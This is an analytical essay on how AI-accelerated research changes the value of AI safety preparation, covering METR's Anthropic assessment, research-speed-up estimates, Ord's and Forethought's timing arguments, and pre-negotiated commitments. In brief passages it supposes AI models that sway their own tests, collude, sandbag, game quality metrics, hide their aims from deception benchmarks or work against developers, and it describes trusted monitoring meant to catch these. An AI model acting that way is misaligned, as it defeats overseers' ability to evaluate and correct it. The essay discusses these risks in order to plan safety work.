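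AI can't make every kind of update cheaper. To set a time horizon for a task, evaluators have to pay a person to do it and time them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. If the best model starts with a time horizon of 12 hours, and that doubles every four months, then in less than six months it would be able to complete half of the new tasks. Tasks twice as long would cost twice as much to time and stay useful for only four months longer.

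Hurried repairs carry a further risk when AI makes them. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to fix the software that was testing it. The company didn't think this had caused a significant problem, but warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that rushed teams may accept code they don't fully understand. In a short window, the pressure would be greater and the model more capable. Teams that maintain their tests beforehand have time to check the repairs and don't have to rely on the model they are trying to assess.

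New models now arrive every few months, and a group can use each release to test how well its tools adapt. It can move a monitor or test bed to the new model and record how many days it takes to get the tool working again. If that takes two days, the group can safely leave the tool alone for a while. If it takes six weeks, the group should rewrite the parts that depend on a particular model, or accept that the tool will be of little use in a short window.

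## How AI research labor changes what a month is worth

A group that had to spend six weeks repairing a broken tool would lose more research late in a window than early, because AI would be getting more research done each week by then. The simple model leaves this out because it uses the same threefold speed-up for every month.

One way to allow for this is to measure a window by its effective research time, which is the research speed-up added up over the window's calendar months:

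E = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T

Here s₁ is the speed-up in the first month, s₂ in the second, and so on to the last month, T. If people do five times as much research in a month as they once did, that month counts as five research months. By this measure, a six-month window with a threefold speed-up is as long as a two-month window with a ninefold speed-up, since both contain 18 research months.

### What METR found at Anthropic

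The best public evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which looked at AI development as a whole rather than at safety research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

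METR mainly measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

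METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

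Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR wrote that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to predict how the speed-up will grow. Even this material might not be conclusive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

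### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra made this argument the day after METR published:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose compute and algorithms used to contribute equally. Algorithmic progress then has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
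2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so labor is only one input to algorithmic progress. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, and only labor has increased, then the increase in labor has to be the square of the increase in progress. Algorithmic progress that is two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The labor speed-up has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, so after several months it may need to be about tenfold.

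Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. She means that it is as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, not that each researcher now has the output of a team of ten. The difference matters for problems in which every step depends on the one before, because a person who thinks ten times as fast can make much more progress on them than a team of ten.

Tenfold labor also speeds up research by less than tenfold. By the square-root rule in Cotra's second step, people who work ten times as fast on the same computers do only about 3.2 times as much research, which happens to be close to the threefold speed-up in the simple model.

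### How far to trust the tenfold figure

Squaring a number magnifies any error in it. The next table applies Cotra's first two steps to several of METR's estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally.

| Measured pace of progress | Pace with only AI's contribution | Algorithmic progress | Labor speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
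| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 times (low end of interval) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.8 times (high end of interval) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 15 |

METR's data are therefore compatible with labor that is three times faster or fifteen times faster, even before anyone questions the formula.

The formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to combine two inputs:

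progress = labor^0.5 × compute^0.5

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a general formula for how progress depends on labor and compute. In the middle case, an extra 1% of labor adds about 0.5% to progress, no matter how much labor there already is. At one extreme, labor and compute can easily replace each other. At the other, more labor is soon useless without more compute.

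AI researchers tend to expect that extra research labor will be of limited use without the capacity to run more experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

METR's main estimate is some evidence against a very tight constraint. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and it is 1 for Cobb-Douglas. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the two inputs weighted equally, no amount of labor could more than double algorithmic progress, but METR's estimate implies a 2.4-fold increase. Either the constraint is looser or the measured acceleration is too high. At an elasticity of 0.8, a 2.4-fold increase would take about eight times the labor, compared with six under Cobb-Douglas.

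The weight on labor matters at least as much. With Cobb-Douglas, the same increase takes less than four times the labor if the exponent on labor is 0.7, but about twenty times if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured the exponent well, which adds to the uncertainty in the table.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the labor speed-up differently (Kwa 2026). He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped only with that, a Cobb-Douglas production function gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8.

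The overall speed-up comes out near 2.8 whether code replaces a researcher's other work well or badly. If it replaces that work badly, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made coding more than twenty times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That would free a great deal of time for their other work. If code replaces other work well, researchers would have moved nearly all of their time into coding, and making it about four times faster would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

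Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. It could be lower still if AI writes longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers' code was perhaps 1.8 times as long when they used AI, and correcting for that brings the estimate down to about two. People also now write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. (Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis, and think it puts too much weight on a single metric.)

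Kwa's estimate covers only coding in the spring, so it doesn't directly contradict Cotra's. But for labor to be ten times faster with eight times as much code, AI would also have to multiply the output of the other half of the job, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues, by 12.5. If code output has since reached twenty times its old level, AI would still have to make that other half five times faster.

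That is hard to reconcile with *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August, the AI agents that Anthropic staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents wrote.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate. Such reports deserve little weight, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed.

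A fourfold to sixfold labor speed-up seems easier to defend than a tenfold one, though the data are too poor to rule out tenfold. By the square-root rule, a fourfold to sixfold labor speed-up corresponds to research going 2 to 2.4 times as fast.

It is harder to say whether the speed-up will keep growing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, and the increase in total research effort makes AI more capable. Davidson takes METR's findings as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to think the loop will then keep accelerating with the same amount of compute.

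Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of their own fast scenario, *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Forethought had earlier used a model to estimate that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

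### A speed-up that grows from 2 to 20

Suppose that a window lasts twelve months and that the research speed-up grows exponentially, from 2 at the start to 20 at the end. Twenty is well above Forethought's median, though inside its range. After t months the speed-up is

s(t) = 2 × 10^(t/12)

and adding it up over the year gives about 94 research months.

| Calendar months | Speed-up at the end of the period | Research months | Share of the total |
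|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3.6 | 8 | 9% |
| 4–6 | 6.3 | 14 | 15% |
| 7–9 | 11 | 26 | 27% |
| 10–12 | 20 | 46 | 49% |

People who take three months to get started lose a quarter of a 12-month window but only 9% of the research. If the speed-up kept growing, a thirteenth month would hold about 22 research months, ten times as many as the first. If people gained that month by pausing AI development, the speed-up would stay at 20 times and the month would be worth nine times the first. In the simple model, adding a month to the window was worth exactly as much as cutting a month from the lag.

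A slow start can still matter. The 9% figure is right only if the window lasts a year. If it closes after six months, the first three months hold 36% of the research. Early safety work may also decide whether people can trust the later models enough to use them, in which case losing that work could mean losing far more than eight research months.

A permanent delay in getting new models loses much more research time than a late start. Suppose safety researchers always get a new model three months after the developer's capabilities researchers do. Their speed-up is then always 44% lower than it could be, and they lose 41 research months over the year, compared with eight for a late start of the same length. A company could prevent this loss cheaply by promising its safety teams access to every internal model from the first day.

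### Results that come too late

Half of the research in this example happens in the last three months, and some of it may come too late to be useful. A new training method helps only after a developer has retrained a model with it, tested the result and replaced the old version. If that takes two months, discoveries from the last two months can't help, and 33 of the 94 research months are wasted. Cutting this delay from two months to one would save 15 of them. Cutting the starting lag from three months to two would gain only about three research months.

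Preparation that helps people apply results quickly is therefore more valuable than such dull work may seem. A developer could keep a tested procedure for retraining its main model on short notice, and decide beforehand which tests a new safety method has to pass. Without this preparation, late research could still be useful if it showed that a planned step was too dangerous, because people could respond by not taking it.

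### What AI doesn't speed up

A single number for the research speed-up also hides large differences between tasks. Suppose a project normally takes twelve months, with eight months of thinking and coding, two of waiting for experiments to run, and two of human review. If AI makes the thinking and coding twenty times faster, the project still takes 4.4 months, an overall speed-up of about 2.7 times. Even if thinking and coding took no time at all, four months of waiting and review would remain.

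More computers can shorten some of the waiting. If they aren't available, and the 2-to-20 figures describe labor rather than research, the square-root rule reduces the year's total from 94 research months to 32. The last three months then account for 37% of the research and the first three for 15%, so the research is spread much more evenly across the window.

When each insight depends on the last, adding more AIs helps less than making them faster. If an argument has twelve such steps and each takes a month of thought, a thousand AIs working at human speed still need a year, while one AI that thinks ten times as fast needs about five weeks. It would be useful to know whether future AI labor will be more like the thousand AIs or the one fast AI, since a company that adds chips may get many more AIs without getting faster ones.

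Physical work gains the least from AI research labor. An Anthropic study of more than 207,000 scientific sessions with Claude estimated that AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16, and that today's technology could roughly double it in computational fields. But laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). A vaccine factory still takes months or years to build, however good its blueprints are. Governments negotiating a treaty also have to consult allies, persuade legislatures and decide whether to trust each other, and AI can shorten these steps only if the people involved let it. For such work, a month near the end of the window is worth about as much as one at the beginning.

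### When capabilities speed up too

Faster safety research doesn't help if AI capabilities advance faster by the same factor. Suppose developers need 94 research months of work to get from the start of the window to its end, and AI speeds up their work and safety research equally. If the speed-up grows from 2-fold to 20-fold, the window lasts a year. With a constant 47-fold speed-up it lasts two months, and with no speed-up it lasts nearly eight years. Safety researchers have 94 research months in each case.

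When AI speeds up research, less time is left for work it can't accelerate. Eight years is enough to build factories, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty, but two months is not. So if AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, it leaves safety worse off overall. Safety gains overall only if AI helps safety research more than capabilities research, or if developers give safety a larger share of the AI labor.

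That share could be tiny, as in Cotra's example of a company that assigns only 100 of its 100,000 AI researchers to safety. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling spending makes research only 1.23 times as fast. If the same is true of doubling AI labor in both safety and capabilities research, a rough calculation suggests that assigning 10,000 AIs to safety instead of 100 would make safety research about four times as fast and slow capabilities research by about 3%. Assigning 50,000 would make safety research more than six times as fast and slow capabilities research by nearly a fifth.

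These figures rest on a weak guess, and copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. But any rule with diminishing returns gives the same general result: moving the first few thousand AIs to a small safety effort helps it a lot and barely slows a huge capabilities effort. A company that refuses to move even a tenth of its AI labor to safety therefore can't really justify the refusal by the effect on its progress.

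Outsiders don't know what share of its compute any leading company devotes to safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. That share would have been one of the most useful numbers in the report.

### Whether people can use what AI produces

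Devoting a large share of AI labor to a problem does little good if nobody can tell whether the output is right. This checking bottleneck, which Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, gets worse as AI speeds up research more.

If employees today would need half of each week to read everything their agents write, then with ten times as much output, they would need five weeks to read what the agents write in one week. Even if they did nothing else, they could read only a fifth of it.

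Suppose the people who check safety research can handle at most five research months' worth in a calendar month. In the 2-to-20 window, the AIs reach that limit before the end of the fifth month, and the excess goes unchecked. The year then yields 52 usable research months instead of 94. Doubling the checkers' capacity would raise the total to 78. A group would have to do more than four years of extra research in advance to gain the same 26 months, because half of that research would go out of date.

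Skipping the checks is risky even if the AI means no harm, because errors build up when one result depends on another. If each result has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of ten has only about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. If each has a 99% chance, that rises to about 90%. An AI trying to mislead people would do more damage, since it could put its errors where they matter most.

The limit on checking is relevant to an old argument about whether present safety research is worth doing. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two views. In the first, human and AI research add up, and AI will soon do so much that what people do now hardly counts. In the second, people end up supervising AI researchers, much as professors supervise graduate students. Their understanding then multiplies what the AIs achieve, so anything they learn now could be worth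 ten times as much in crunch time.

One person who replied to the post doubts that supervisors' knowledge of a problem will be the bottleneck for long. They think a bigger obstacle will be that people can't safely use the stronger models because their methods for overseeing AI aren't good enough. Better methods, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or verifying its proofs, would also help with every problem, whereas expertise in a problem helps only with that one. The post's author doubts that anyone could show how much safer such methods make a model, because nobody can measure the risk. That objection is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened. But people can measure how often a checking method catches errors they planted, and a method that catches 95% is clearly better than one that catches 60%.

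### Which preparation gains and which loses

The next table compares several improvements in a twelve-month window, first with the simple model's constant threefold speed-up and then with one that grows from twofold to twentyfold. As before, people start with 12 usable months of stored research and lose three months to the response lag. A gain of 0.05 again means about 5% more useful work. The row for AI labor uses Cook and Corlouer's guess.

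| Improvement | Constant threefold speed-up | Speed-up growing from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One more month of stored work | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Response lag one month shorter | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 10% more research in every month | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Twice as many AIs on safety research | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| One more month at the end of the window | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Stored work loses the most value. Two years of effort produce 12 usable months of it, which is only as much as researchers would do in the last three weeks of the window. This applies to research that AI could easily repeat. Findings that people need before they can trust AI with research keep their value, because AI can't safely supply them later. Work that depends on construction or long negotiations also keeps its value.

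Cutting the response lag is worth about half as much as before, though it is still worth more than six months of stored work. Better tools become more valuable because they speed up much more research. In a twelve-month window, a test bed that makes research 10% faster is now worth about 17 months of stored work, up from a little over five.

The largest gains come from extra time at the end and from a larger share of AI labor. Both depend on what developers agree to do when AI is most useful to them for other things, so neither can be finished early the way a research result can. A company that has made no promise by then would give up twenty months' worth of its own research for every month it paused.

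## Which work to do beforehand and which to leave for later

If AI can repeat a year of today's research in a few weeks, people preparing for the window need a way to decide what to do now and what to leave for later. Ord wrote his 2014 essay on the timing of labor when AI did almost no research, but its ideas still appear in later arguments.

His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the less clearly people can tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. They would have wasted less effort by starting later, when they knew more.

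Several kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. A movement that is training the wrong specialists wastes fewer years if it finds out soon. New skills and improvements to an organization are useful for longer if they come sooner. Money and supporters gained early can also multiply. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He was least sure about starting early on research whose steps have to follow one another, because examples from business suggested that it needed a head start of only a couple of years.

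Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that growth or better direction was worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real or gives a new field enough credibility to attract academics.

Those estimates depend on a long wait. Ord cited surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. A movement that grows 20% a year is nearly a hundred times larger after 25 years, but only 1.44 times larger after two. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can study fairly capable models. Someone who expects the window to open within two years should therefore do more specific research and less recruiting than Ord recommended in 2014.

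All of this depends on when the window opens, and Ord says in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to predict this precisely. He also says that later workers may have better tools, but if those tools are AI, the window has to be long enough for people to use them.

### The case for waiting

Researchers at Forethought make the case for waiting in *Which questions can’t we punt?* (to punt a question is to put it off). Their argument concerns AI strategy, the study of how AI might develop and what people should do about it. It has four steps:

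1. Researchers have more open questions about AI strategy than they have time to answer.
2. At some point, AI and greater public attention will give people far more capacity for this research.
3. The work researchers add today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or makes AI's help come sooner or work better.
4. Researchers should therefore concentrate on decisions that can't wait.

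The third step relies on diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, as in the simple model, an extra year of work on a question that will get 100 researcher-years in total is worth about a hundredth as much as an extra year on a question that will get only one.

To make the second step concrete, the post defines an early period that ends a month or two after strategy research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. The extra time allows the new capacity to produce its first results. The post's "eyeballed" guess is that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. If the hundredfold capacity arrived just as a two-month window opened, waiting for those results would take half or all of the window.

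The argument also assumes that progress is fairly continuous, so small transformations usually come before the corresponding big ones. If AI went from modestly helpful to uncontrollable in a few weeks, later researchers would never get to do the work left for them. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for long windows than for short ones.

Forethought's researchers would put off designing legal systems for life alongside superintelligent agents, or deciding who gets which galaxies. They would assume that such late-stage questions can wait unless someone finds a reason to work on them now. Even for the questions they put off, they would often spend a little time on a rough answer, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

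They would still study which of society's checks and balances will stop working as AI takes on more roles, because people have to repair those before they fail. They would also work on basic concepts. AI may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it is good at inventing better ones, so clearer concepts could make the research AI does later more useful.

### Discounting work instead of dropping it

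Ord replied in the comments that the argument would work if people knew for certain which topics would later receive more than a hundred times as much work. But if a topic has a 50% chance of receiving that much and a 50% chance of receiving no appreciable extra work, early work on it keeps about half its expected value. One project is quite often more than twice as good as another, so the late-stage project may still be the better choice.

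He then worked out what this means for a whole portfolio. If p is the chance that later work overtakes a topic, and x is the amount of work people do on it beforehand, then with logarithmic returns

value of one more unit of early work ≈ (1 − p) / x

The best division of effort makes this value the same for every topic, so x should be proportional to 1 − p. A topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much early work as an equally important topic with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. A group of 16 researchers covering these three topics would assign ten people to the one that AI won't overtake, five to the 50% topic and one to the 90% topic. Ord concluded that the chance of later AI help is an important factor in choosing what to work on, but "isn't a filter."

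His result assumes, for simplicity, that a topic gets either overwhelming help or none, and he wasn't sure how best to relax that assumption. Suppose a group puts five researcher-years into each of its topics, and AI is certain to do ten researcher-years of work on another topic. The group's first year on that topic would be worth only half as much as another year on any of the others, so the group should leave it alone. Enormous help that is uncertain only reduces how much early work a topic deserves, but even modest help can be a reason to drop the topic completely if that help is certain. The group should therefore estimate the chance that each topic will get almost no help.

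One of the post's authors accepted Ord's mathematics but thought a simple discount was the wrong way to use it. Early work on a late-stage topic matters mainly if AI help fails to arrive, so researchers should ask how much their work would achieve in that situation. For example, AI companies might be in such a rush that they used only a fifth as much outside advice as usual. A topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken would then keep a tenth of its value rather than half. But the companies might instead be desperate for any finished analysis, in which case the topic could keep more than half. The author was unsure which is more likely, and added that people may be able to make AI help arrive when it otherwise wouldn't.

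Ord agreed that this was technically the correct approach and that it is sometimes easy to follow. Researchers can do a late-stage project as though people will have no AI advice when they need the results. For an emergency plan, that would mean filling in the details now and keeping the plan short enough for tired officials to follow on their own.

The post's author and Ord continued to disagree about how often anyone can be more than 90% sure that AI will do the work in time. The post's author thought people could be that sure about many topics, and compared it to predicting, before the Industrial Revolution, that people would get much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. Ord thought few topics would qualify, because outsiders might not have access to the best models, people might need the answer early to give ideas time to spread, and AI might become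 good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work.

The moon comparison is fair if people have a long time to use their new abilities, as they did between the first factories and the first rockets. In a window of months, Ord's reasons for doubt seem stronger. Suppose the chance that AI finishes a topic in time is 10% in a two-month window, 60% in a one-year window and 95% in a three-year window. By his rule, the topic should get 90%, 40% and 5% as much early work as an equally important topic that AI will never take over. The common claim that short windows favor preparation is right for work that AI can eventually do well, provided people can still use the results in so little time.

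### Doing what AI will be worst at

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people preparing now should ask what AIs will be "most comparatively disadvantaged in" when crunch time comes. This means comparing tasks with each other, and AI may be better than people at all of them. Suppose AI makes research software 20 times faster to write and a factory 1.5 times faster to build. A month spent on the software now would save 1.5 days during the window, while a month spent on the factory would save 20 days.

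Cotra expects AI to be best at tasks where success shows quickly. Developers can quickly check whether code runs, so they can train a model on the result millions of times. A year-long project with thousands of workers gives far less feedback. AI might therefore design an excellent mask but be of little help in making ten billion of them. Dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, could also arrive before AI is much use at manufacturing, so she wants protective stockpiles in place beforehand.

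Her other main example is social consensus. She thinks an idea such as a US–China treaty to slow AI progress takes years to become familiar enough that people would think of asking AIs to work out the details. Once people wanted the treaty, an AI could draft it in an afternoon.

Governments also need time to get through red tape, which makes it harder for them than for companies to adopt AI. Cotra worries that the companies will have "fast cars" and their regulators "horses and buggies." An agency that gets approval now to use AI on confidential documents could switch to a better model during the window without repeating the paperwork.

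A task can be hard for AI and still not be worth doing, so Cotra's rule only helps people choose among tasks that matter. AI's weak points may also change during a long window. Cotra thinks AI might control large numbers of robots only a year or two after it outperforms human experts at all computer-based work. If that happened early in a three-year window, factories might go up much faster than they do today.

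### Buying access in advance

Anyone outside the AI companies who plans to rely on AI labor will need access to it. Cotra thinks a company might keep its best models to itself, or sell access only at a very high price because it could use the same chips to train an even better model.

A funder can hedge against a rise in the price of computing power by holding chips or chipmakers' shares in reserve. Suppose a funder has $100 million in cash when the price rises fivefold. It can buy only a fifth as much computing power as before. If it had put half the money into chipmakers' shares and they had tripled, it would have $200 million and could buy two fifths as much. This hedge is only partial because the shares rose less than the price of computing power and the funder held just half its money in them.

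Owning chips is a closer hedge, since the funder has the same amount of computing power whatever the price. But if the funder has rented the chips out on a six-month lease, a short window could close before it gets them back. The funder would also need permission to run the latest models on its own chips, which Cotra says might require a deal with the company that developed the models.

No hedge helps if the company refuses to sell access. In 2025, Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other at the start of crunch time, so competition would push them to keep selling access. She was much less sure about what would happen afterward. If AI keeps speeding up each company's progress, a small lead can grow, and a company with a large lead can keep its best models secret with less risk from competitors. Anthropic already had unreleased models when METR examined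 it, so some gap between internal and public models exists.

The gap has more time to grow in a long window, so an outside group should try to get a contract that covers models the company has not yet built, including any it uses only internally. The company may well refuse, but it is more likely to agree now than when it has a large lead to protect.

### Making later AI labor usable

Once people have access to AI labor, they still need to give it useful work and check the results. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, suggests how to prepare for this. He thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI becomes the best or the worst technology people have ever built.

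Hobbhahn wants safety teams to have procedures ready for each new model. One of his examples is trusted monitoring, in which a model that people have good reason to trust watches another model for dangerous behavior. Before the new model arrives, the team prepares tests of whether it would collude with other models and whether it deliberately underperforms. When it arrives, the team first checks that it isn't hiding its abilities, because if it is, the other results could be misleading. If it passes every test, the team starts using it as a monitor that day.

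He would also prepare metrics, because people may have to choose among thousands of proposals from AIs with little time to understand them. The metrics have to be hard to game, since the AIs might try to make bad work look good. Researchers could also write clearly defined project proposals for AIs to carry out later, especially projects that many AIs can work on in parallel.

Hobbhahn also asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable gain in safety. He suggests that a new organization test its method in six runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, from about $6,300 to $200,000. If safety improved predictably, a funder would pay for larger runs; otherwise, the organization would close or try again. Such tests are worth doing before the window, because a funder who suddenly has billions to spend needs to know where more money will help.

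A later experiment supports preparing metrics but casts doubt on the written proposals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. The AIs read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a smaller scale, using public benchmarks to measure progress. Their best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior, also worked on larger models, and did better than the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

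Starting the AIs off with the humans' ideas didn't improve their results. A large collection of project proposals may therefore be worth little, at least for problems that people can already measure. Eight hours isn't long for a human researcher, but the result is still evidence against spending years writing proposals of this kind.

The AIs could make progress because somebody had already built the benchmarks. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and groups it with the conceptual work that current AI is less suited to. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that researchers can now measure common failures, but that the success of alignment research is enormously hard to measure. For example, a model that hides its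 real aims could do very well on a deception benchmark.

David Africa draws a similar lesson for funders. As AI makes research cheaper to carry out, he would stop funding more capacity to implement it and invest in senior researchers who are good at choosing directions. He thought it unlikely that AI would be able, within 18 months, to judge whether a formal definition captures the right concern. Progress has been so fast that this forecast may not hold, but for now AI still seems better at running experiments than at knowing what to measure.

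Hobbhahn expects AIs as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worthwhile because he wants each AI system, as soon as it arrives, to help make the next one safe. Most of the benefit would therefore come early in the window, before AI can build better procedures for itself.

Some of the work will be slow even with excellent AI. Improving the physical security of a data center can take months or years, and so can getting a company with start-up habits to behave more like a military organization. *What's the short timeline plan?* discusses what an AI company should do if it won't accept more than a three-month delay. At a minimum, it calls for the company to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company should also be sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't successfully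 working against its developers. It has to start on physical security long before the window opens. It can prepare monitoring early too, but it can't complete its checks until it has the actual model.

### Six tasks and three windows

We can compare tasks by asking how long each one takes, how much AI speeds it up, and how much of the early work will still be usable. The last two combine into a simple formula for the calendar time that a month of preparation saves in the window:

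months saved = usable share / AI speed-up

The table applies it to six tasks. All the inputs are guesses, and the times in the window leave out the response lag.

| Task | Time needed today | Time needed in the window | Usable share | Saved by a month of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile protective equipment | 18 months | 12 months | 90% | 18 days |
| Build support for a treaty to slow AI | 36 months | 24 months | 70% | 14 days |
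| Arrange access to models and chips | 4 months | 3 months | 80% | 18 days |
| Design measures of hidden misalignment | 12 months | 4 months | 60% | 6 days |
| Build a monitoring system | 6 months | 1 month | 50% | 2.5 days |
| Find training fixes for a measurable failure | 6 months | 2 weeks | 20% | half a day |

To decide whether a task can wait, we add the three-month response lag to the time the task needs in the window. If nobody prepares, the training fixes are ready three and a half months after the window opens, monitoring after four, access after six, the measures after seven, the equipment after 15 and the support for a treaty after 27. The next table shows when to do each task if people know how long the window will last.

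| Task | 2-month window | 12-month window | 36-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Before | Before | Before, if the danger could come early |
| Support for a treaty | Little use | Before | Before |
| Access to models and chips | Little use | Before | Before, if it is cheap |
| Measures of hidden misalignment | Before | Before | Before |
| Monitoring system | Before | Before | A basic version before |
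| Training fixes | Little use | In the window | In the window |

In a two-month window, the lag leaves no time for anything that needs a new decision. Equipment can help if hospitals already have it, and the measures can help if the company already uses them. Half of the monitoring system would need rebuilding, which takes about two weeks with AI's help. If staff don't have to wait for approval, they could run it for the remaining six weeks. Access to chips is of little use to an organization still deciding what to run on them, and two months is too short to negotiate a treaty, however popular the idea is.

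More of the tasks are worth doing in advance for a twelve-month window than for a two-month one. Without preparation, the equipment would be ready three months after the window closed, and a group might spend half the window arranging access to AI. The monitoring system may be worth building beforehand, even though it saves few days for the effort it takes, because other AI research may have to wait for it.

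In a three-year window, people who haven't prepared beforehand can still have the equipment for the last 21 months. If a pandemic is equally likely at any time in the window, about 42% of the risk comes before they have it. They should start building support for a treaty beforehand, because otherwise they would have only nine months left to negotiate. They could start on the measures late and still finish in the seventh month, but research before then would have to go ahead without those measures.

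Some of these answers would change if AI turned out to be better at a task than the table assumes. If AI made designing measures twelve times faster instead of three, people could have the measures four months after a window opened, and leaving the design work until later would be reasonable in a three-year window. The answer for training fixes is less likely to change. Even if 80% of the early work stayed usable, a month of it would save only two days.

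Groups can soon replace guesses about AI's abilities with test results. Cotra wants funders and the organizations they support to test repeatedly whether AI can do their work. A group could give each new model a small part of every task on its list, and stop doing a task in advance once AI can do it quickly and people can check the result.

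## Agreements made in advance and bargaining under time pressure

Even if AI drafted a treaty, governments would have to find a way to verify each other's compliance. AI companies that wanted to slow down together would have the same problem, and a short window could close before they solved it.

### The parts of a commitment

A pre-negotiated commitment is an agreement that parties make before the window opens and that takes effect during it. It specifies the parties, a trigger, what they must do once the trigger occurs, how to verify that they have done it, and the penalty if they don't.

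For example, four AI companies might sign a contract today. If inspectors report that AI does most of the research at any of them, all four must move 30% of their computing power to safety research within a week and keep it there for six months. The inspectors can read the usage records of every large data center. Each company deposits $5 billion with a bank and loses the money if it breaks the contract.

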